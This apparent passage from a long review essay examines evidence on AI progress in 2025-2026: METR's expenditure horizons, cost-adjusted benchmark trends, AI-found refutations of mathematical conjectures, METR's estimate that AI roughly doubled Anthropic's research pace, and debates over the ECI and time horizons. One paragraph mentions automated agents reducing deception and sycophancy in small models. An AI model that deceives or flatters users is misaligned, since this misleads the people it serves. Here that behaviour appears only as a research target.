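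METR's July 2026 study compared what models and people achieve for the money spent. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Since 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Using interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind each entry, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement by people costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on the March 2026 record.

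The agents' recorded scores were too optimistic because training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest is partly selecting lucky runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. GPT-5.5 had a real gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. For the newer models, progress was roughly linear in the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their changes, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

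METR summarizes each curve by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved an improvement of about 4% with $10,000, more than twice as much as the best agent.

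These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. At $1,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs. METR thinks its setup wasted many of these experiments, although it doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much. The results also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that the study omits Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, which should lengthen its horizon.

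### What remains at equal spending

If newer models score higher only because people spend more on each question, the models themselves have improved less than their scores have. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tested this in *The Price of Progress* (2025), using prices and benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025. They selected the models that offered the best score for their price at release, and estimated how fast scores rose with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. They measured progress in log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), because a score can't go above 100%.

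| Benchmark | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at equal cost | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% |

On GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year at the full rate of progress, but only to about 66% at equal cost. About half of the progress on science questions therefore came with higher spending, compared with less than a fifth in software and mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it improved models at software and mathematics without directly making each answer more expensive. The software figure rests on only 13 data points. Cost also depends on both model size and answer length, so longer reasoning doesn't account for all of the GPQA Diamond progress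 that came with higher spending.

The contrast was starker in METR's contest, where the two oldest models achieved nothing with $10,000 and the newest achieved 1% to 1.5% with the same amount. The newer models kept their whole advantage in that contest when spending was equal.

Hoel's objection about cost is right for any one model, since each equal gain requires multiplying the compute, as AlphaProof's scores show. He quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely, who doubted that a system could transform much if a day's worth of tasks cost $1 billion. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, and by about 31 for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond. If prices keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, an answer that costs ten times too much today will be affordable in about 12 to 17 months. Meanwhile, the cost of setting a new record rose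 by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Cost is therefore a real obstacle to getting the best result now, but a much smaller one for anyone who can wait.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, an analysis on LessWrong, addresses the same objection using METR's time horizons. It counts a task as a success only if the model completes it for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost, with limits ranging from 1/4 down to 1/32. The author concludes that rising costs do not explain the growth in what models can do.

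### Whether the starting point sets a limit

The Intrinsic Perspective made the stronger objection that search can't take a model far beyond where it started. This is close to true for independent attempts by a fixed model, which help only with problems the model can already solve occasionally. AlphaEvolve weakens the objection, since 15 small changes led to a program that the model would practically never have written in one go. But the model still had to be able to suggest each change, and in fields where it lacks good ideas, the search stalls much as Hoel predicted.

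The objection fails once a lab trains the model on what the search has found. Hubert and colleagues compared how much search AlphaProof needed at different stages of its training. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Each round of search produced proofs that the network couldn't yet find easily, and training on them gave the next round a better starting point. AlphaProof didn't need a stronger model to supply the solutions, unlike the method Cai and colleagues used to get past the limits of ordinary reinforcement learning.

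Hoel knew that AlphaProof trained on variants of the contest problems, but he counted this training as search too, reasoning that the system was searching for better parameters. By that definition pretraining is also search, since it adjusts parameters to improve predictions. The word then covers every kind of machine learning, so calling a method search no longer shows that it has a limit.

AlphaProof's training has its own limits. It took about 80,000 TPU-days, relied on a checker that doesn't accept wrong proofs, and stayed within competition mathematics. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues called it a "natural next step" to train the next base models on AlphaEvolve's results. By then AlphaEvolve had already helped its successors in a smaller way by speeding up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

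## Whether these methods produce new ideas, in mathematics and in AI research

The people who set the contest problems given to AlphaProof already knew how to solve them. Open problems are a better test of whether a method can produce new ideas, because nobody has written down a solution that a model could have learned. In 2026 AI systems solved several open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

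### Three conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs, since every pair belongs to two points. A distance of √65 gives more pairs. Because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49), each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit therefore gives about 8n pairs. Larger grids allow numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

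In May 2026, OpenAI's internal model disproved this by showing that for some fixed ε there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than that. The Decoder reported at the time that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Hoel's question, whether the model was smarter or had only searched for longer, is hard to answer from outside, but Xiao Ma repeated the result with a public model, which gives some evidence. Ma gave the public model a hint that the conjecture was false. This removed a large part of the difficulty, because people who believe a conjecture spend their time trying to prove it. The hint did not include the construction, so the model still had to come up with that.

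The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. One example sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes this map, so its inverse is also a polynomial map. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant.

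By July 2026, work with Fable, one of Anthropic's models, had produced a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify. This requires calculating a determinant and showing that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. Tao also thought that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Three polynomials of degree up to 5 in three variables have 168 coefficients in total, so even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps to try. Something had to direct the search to a tiny part of that space, and giving a search that direction is a large part of what mathematicians mean by an idea, even when the final object is only a list of coefficients.

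The third case comes from computer science. In the problem 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false" and has to find values for n variables that satisfy all of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The best method people had found takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, which for 100 variables is about 400 billion instead of 10³⁰. Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit, an idea called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For some number c greater than 1, no method would always finish in fewer than cⁿ steps.

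OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October 2026. For every c above 1, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. This doesn't make 3-SAT easy, because an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would also refute the hypothesis, and 2^√n grows faster than any power of n. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December. But many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and they lost that support.

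Checking an algorithm takes more than checking a counterexample, because the algorithm has to be correct and fast on every possible input. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* how researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could evidently understand the idea and improve its presentation. Anthropic then posted its own refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Luck is unlikely to explain why two companies' models reached the same famous result within weeks of each other.

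In November, mathematicians and AI together produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. A Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

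### One Einstein or a thousand undergraduates

Hoel's comparison implied that search would not produce discoveries of this size, which proved wrong in mathematics. A thousand undergraduates with a reliable checker can beat the experts on a well-posed problem. The models may also no longer be much like undergraduates. Both the base models and the amount of search grew between 2024 and 2026, and the published results don't separate their effects.

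Four of these five results are refutations, though. A refutation often consists of one object, such as a set of points, a map or an algorithm, and a system can propose many candidates and discard the bad ones. A model also has no reputation to lose by trying constructions that most experts think impossible. The Riemann hypothesis is the exception, since a proof has to cover infinitely many cases. The successes also don't show how often the models failed. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October alone, and its models had surely attempted more problems than that.

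People had posed all five problems already, some of them generations earlier, and had agreed on what would count as a solution. Einstein is famous partly for deciding which problem mattered and which assumption to give up. The mathematical results hardly test that ability, but AI research does, because a lab has to choose among thousands of possible changes to its models without knowing whether any of them will work.

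### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on AI research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

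The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress has become roughly twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

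The result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reasonable alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

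The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) to see how much depends on the trend lines. The data also fit a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The public models alone could reflect a jump without lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, because they continue the steeper line. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

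Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

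METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, "perhaps" about 80%. Outsiders can't check this figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that was most important to the conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

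### Faster research or later reinforcement learning

Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one that OpenAI got from reasoning models in 2024, arriving a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with Anthropic's. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again after reasoning models doubled it, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, but it isn't.

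METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the current speed-up. A late start in reinforcement learning could explain even a full year of faster progress at Anthropic, since OpenAI kept up its own faster pace for more than a year when AI could do much less research. A long acceleration at Anthropic is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI caused it.

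The interviews are mixed as well. Of 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of those called it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, labeling it only as a factor other than AI.

The published evidence for an acceleration is much stronger than the published evidence for its cause. METR's staff also saw the unpublished evidence and had no obvious motive to exaggerate, so their judgement deserves some weight. Future data could help identify the cause. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should keep rising along the steeper line or fall back, whereas if better models keep speeding up research, the line should get even steeper.

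### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic project and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps, and the figures used here for the first step are only an example.

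AI capability grows through better methods and more training compute. Suppose methods normally supply 60% of progress and compute 40%. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the rate of progress requires methods to supply 160% of the old total instead of 60%, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor between 2 and 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

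speed of improvement in methods = √(labour × compute for experiments)

and with a fixed supply of experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the higher pace takes more and more labour. Cotra ends up at about 10 times, with a wide margin. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models. A tenfold gain here doesn't mean giving each researcher nine assistants, who would get in each other's way. It means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one.

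The second step assumes that only labour has grown unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments too. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour alone would have to rise about sixfold to make software progress 2.7 times as fast. If R&D compute rises in step with labour, both need to rise only 2.7-fold, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

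This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because experiments are a separate use of chips. But Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives rather than from figures for its experiments. And if AI assistance made the extra compute worth buying, one could fairly count the compute's effect as AI's contribution too. If the experiments matter this much, a regulator could slow progress considerably by limiting compute for research.

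### More code but hardly more experiments

Data that OpenAI published on its own research in November 2026 help show where the extra labour goes. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the charts as showing that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and that code per contributor had grown along with it, to perhaps eight times its earlier level. The number of experiments per researcher, however, had almost levelled off.

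Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace of research at one company, the other should show a large effect too. The flat line suggests that coding no longer holds OpenAI's researchers back. Research may still have sped up if the experiments have become larger or better chosen.

By a rough calculation, an eightfold increase in code would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. This assumes that coding was half of a researcher's work and that the other half went no faster. Using a square root as before, each researcher's output becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as large. With Greenblatt's exponent and no additional compute for experiments, software then improves 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. If software supplies 60% of all progress, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast (0.6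 × 1.8 + 0.4). The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with a real but moderate acceleration, somewhat below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

dprkay reads from an earlier OpenAI chart that token spending per researcher doubled between 10 July and 15 August, and reached $7,500 a day at the 90th percentile. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI a tenth of that, the company could afford only a few more doublings unless it wasted fewer tokens.

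### Carrying out an idea and choosing one

AI is very good at research whose results a computer can score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which models try to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Much original research requires reproducing earlier work, but when a model reproduces a paper, someone else has already chosen the question and the method.

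In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic went further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had the agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is real research, and the agents had to invent the methods they tested. But the "well-characterized" in the title is an important condition. Each failure came with a measurement, so the agents could try a method, read the score and try again, much as AlphaEvolve does.

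Without a score, models do much worse. In the TASTE test by Baig, Joren and Benton, also from August, models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%, and with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% about once in 25 tries, so the result is weak evidence that the best model had any research judgement. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

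The test is imperfect, because experts also disagree about which proposals are better, and a proposal they dislike may still succeed. Even so, models from the same companies are solving famous problems in mathematics, and the contrast with these scores suggests that current methods improve the ability to solve a stated problem far more than the ability to judge which problem is worth the effort. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable reward, and the value of a research direction may take years to become clear.

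The labs' own staff report something similar. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though some credited Codex with insights for the next model. Bot Mutiny reports that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

A lab can still gain a great deal from help with execution. If agents can test 20 ideas in the time that one used to take, researchers with mediocre judgement will find more good ones. The number of useful experiments then depends on compute. Since a poor idea takes as much compute to test as a good one, judgement becomes more valuable as coding gets easier.

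### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Researchers call a very rapid version of this an intelligence explosion. It would require each improvement to speed up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If the loop has a fifth of the necessary strength and a lab makes its AI 10% better, the better AI helps the lab gain another 2%, then another 0.4%, and so on. The total gain approaches 12.5%, so AI's help increases it by a quarter without starting an explosion.

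Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping the same pace takes exponentially more resources, so labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra uses the same observation to reach a tenfold gain in labour, so the two disagree more about how strong this effect is than about how it works. Part of Naam's case, written in September, was that measured progress showed no runaway acceleration. METR's estimate, published six weeks later, weakens that point, though a one-time doubling is not runaway acceleration. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the assessment.

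Davidson describes the strength of the loop with a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of inputs to AI research

If r is above 1, progress accelerates after AI takes over the research, even with a fixed stock of chips, and if r is below 1, progress slows. Methods that work better at larger scale can make r look too high, because labs have measured the benefit of new methods while their training runs were growing. In an explosion driven by software alone, the runs would stay about the same size.

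In Davidson's invented example, removing the effect of the larger training run lowered a company's yearly gain from 3.3 times to 2.5 times. If inputs to research tripled in the same year, r falls from 1.10 (ln 3.3 ÷ ln 3) to 0.83 (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3). Davidson considers the effect small, since companies probably compare methods only months apart. Reducing r by a quarter is small compared with the other uncertainties, but when r is just above 1, it can change the outcome by moving r below 1. Companies could show how large the effect is by publishing how their new methods perform at last year's scale.

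After the METR assessment appeared, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that there was much stronger evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately stronger evidence that an explosion would follow. In his view, doubling the pace mainly through labour rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, which say that extra labour is useless without extra compute, though compute could still become the limit later.

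That inference assumes that growth in research compute has not also sped up. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased compute along with its AI labour, the company's experience doesn't show that labour alone can speed up research. METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to the old pace of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team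 without AI. They largely accept METR's attribution, so the dispute over reinforcement learning and compute also applies to their forecast. The forecast also requires AI to become good at judging research, and the latest models still do no better than chance at this.

Davidson thinks the loop may or may not sustain itself. Even if it never does, he expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI can do all of AI research.

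## Whether capabilities are growing more slowly or faster

Claims that AI progress has doubled in speed or stalled require a scale for measuring what AI can do. Most of the debate relies on two, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both use item-response theory, a method from educational testing that simultaneously estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty.

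### How the two measures work

The ECI gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce the scores that models have actually achieved:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, and one with an ability of 150 should score 73%. Raising ability from 160 to 170 increases the expected score only from 88% to 95%. A single benchmark is therefore little help in comparing models far above or below its difficulty, so Epoch AI combines dozens of them, using models that have taken both old and new tests to put the results on a common scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

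The time horizon counts in human working time instead. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built the version it used until mid-2026, which has 228 software tasks. METR timed software engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure. Each model then tried the tasks several times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

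ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which p is 50%. It does not depend on how long the model takes.

*tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a β of about 0.56, which means that doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would have a 36% chance of completing a task of four and a half hours.

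### Why equal steps on a chart may not be equal

Neither scale measures usefulness directly. Steady progress on the ECI means gaining the same number of points each year, while steady progress on METR's chart means the horizon grows by the same factor each year. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate an abstract ability score for each model, then rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart and got results almost identical to METR's horizons. So whether progress looks steady or exponential depends partly on whether one measures it in points or hours.

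They also found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the early part of METR's trend is a poor guide to how much models improved.

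Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale measures AI capability in equal steps, as Celsius does for temperature. Without such a scale, Lewis thinks the data can't settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". Even a bend in a trend line could come from a change in the size of the scale's steps. But it would be an odd coincidence if the steps on several scales built from different tests all changed size at about the same time.

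METR's trend is more robust than its individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

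### The acceleration of 2024

An early analysis by Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both dates come before Hoel's article about a plateau. The first comes five months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models explain the acceleration in the time horizon better than the one in the ECI, unless the April 2024 estimate is a little early. It could easily be, because it is based on so few record-setting models.

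In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration more thoroughly, on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the others itself, one from several sets of mathematics problems and one from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. To each measure it fitted eight curves:

| Curve | What it would mean for progress |
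|---|---|
| One straight line | No change of pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| A line with at most one bend | One change of pace, at a date the data choose |
| A line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time | Slight continuing acceleration |
| Quadratic | Continuing acceleration |
| Power law | Continuing acceleration |
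| Exponential | Strong continuing acceleration |
| Hyperbola | Acceleration to infinity at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. So Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. Its broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of selecting the data, such as using only record-setting models or using every main release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

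Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across these three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI does not attribute the acceleration to written-out reasoning alone, because labs also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute at answer time within the same few months.

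Two straight lines describe steady progress with a single change of pace. An exponential curve or a hyperbola describes progress that keeps getting faster, as one would expect if AI were already speeding up its own development. On individual measures, several of these steeper curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether progress was still accelerating in April 2026.

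A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Models on that benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs have not trained for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a bend in the trend.

Epoch AI warns that its evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, but the acceleration may be even narrower than that. WeirdML showed no acceleration, although a program can score its tasks too. If that result holds up, progress doesn't speed up just because answers are easy to check. Labs also have to train models for that kind of work.

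### GPT-5 and the talk of a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people took it as a sign that progress was slowing. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model "a small step for intelligence" and wrote that, apart from o1 and o3, the models since GPT-4 had brought incremental updates. GPT-5 also moved some readers towards the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. A month later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that anyone persuaded by a disappointing model had probably misunderstood their argument.

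GPT-5 was a small step up from the best models of the previous few months. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80% success, the record time horizon rose from 20 minutes to 25. On the ECI, GPT-5 was only 1.3 points ahead of o3-pro, which OpenAI had released in June.

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, while GPT-4 scored about 7 points higher than GPT-3.5. That is a faster rate of improvement even though GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and GPT-4 came only one year after GPT-3.5, but the margins of error for the older models are wide. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in o1 and o3, so little of it was new in GPT-5. When a company releases a new model every few months, a single release will rarely seem impressive, even if progress is fast.

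Whether progress seems slow also depends on what people expected. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. By this measure, progress was about 50% faster than normal. Greenblatt nevertheless became less confident that AI would soon automate AI research, and lowered the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Progress had fallen short of the rapid scenario Greenblatt had considered plausible for 2025, which would have put horizons at around eight hours by August.

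Greenblatt also noticed that the data fitted a one-time jump with o3 followed by a return to the old pace, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. That pace proved too slow, as it implies a horizon of just under five hours in early February 2026, starting from GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR changed its set of tasks in between, but when it measured 14 older models again, the new figures mostly stayed within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

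The sceptics' case is stronger when models are measured at 80% success rather than 50%. A reader of tdo's post thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes counted strongly against *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of runaway progress, whose curve required about four hours by the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at only about one hour, which was on the trend or slightly below it, while its 50% horizon was slightly above. These measurements contradict both the claim that progress slowed after GPT-5 and the most dramatic forecasts of 2025.

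### What the measures showed in 2026

Todd asked whether a new acceleration had begun in early 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the first Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months, but when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, it fell on the existing trend. Todd suspected that the two indexes contained different tests, but a commenter pointed out that both estimates came from the same Anthropic data. The conversion only allowed Mythos to be compared with models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had previously lagged on this measure, so its models could have improved unusually quickly without the frontier speeding up. Todd thought luck or an unusually large training run was the most likely explanation.

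By November, after OpenAI's pretraining loss had also begun to fall much faster, Kinniment and colleagues at METR had found that the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon had been about one hour.

Their doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the 3.5 months in the early-2026 essay on METR's time horizons. This supports the view that models have kept up the faster pace that began in 2024, with little sign of a second acceleration in 2026. A horizon of 27 hours does not look like an acceleration either. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and by March she thought that guess "much too conservative". The new tasks may be harder than old tasks of the same length, in which case her March view could still be right.

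Such comparisons have become difficult because the test's tasks are too short for current models. The longest task in the old set took people about 30 hours. Todd estimated from Mythos's other scores that its horizon would be about 40 hours, longer than the test could measure. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because the test had few very long tasks, and the human times for those were more often guesses. With four attempts per task, adding 50 new tasks of 40 hours each would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, or about four years for one person. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks may not get harder for AI at the same rate as the present ones. Horizons could then rise sharply or level off even if models improved at the same pace as before.

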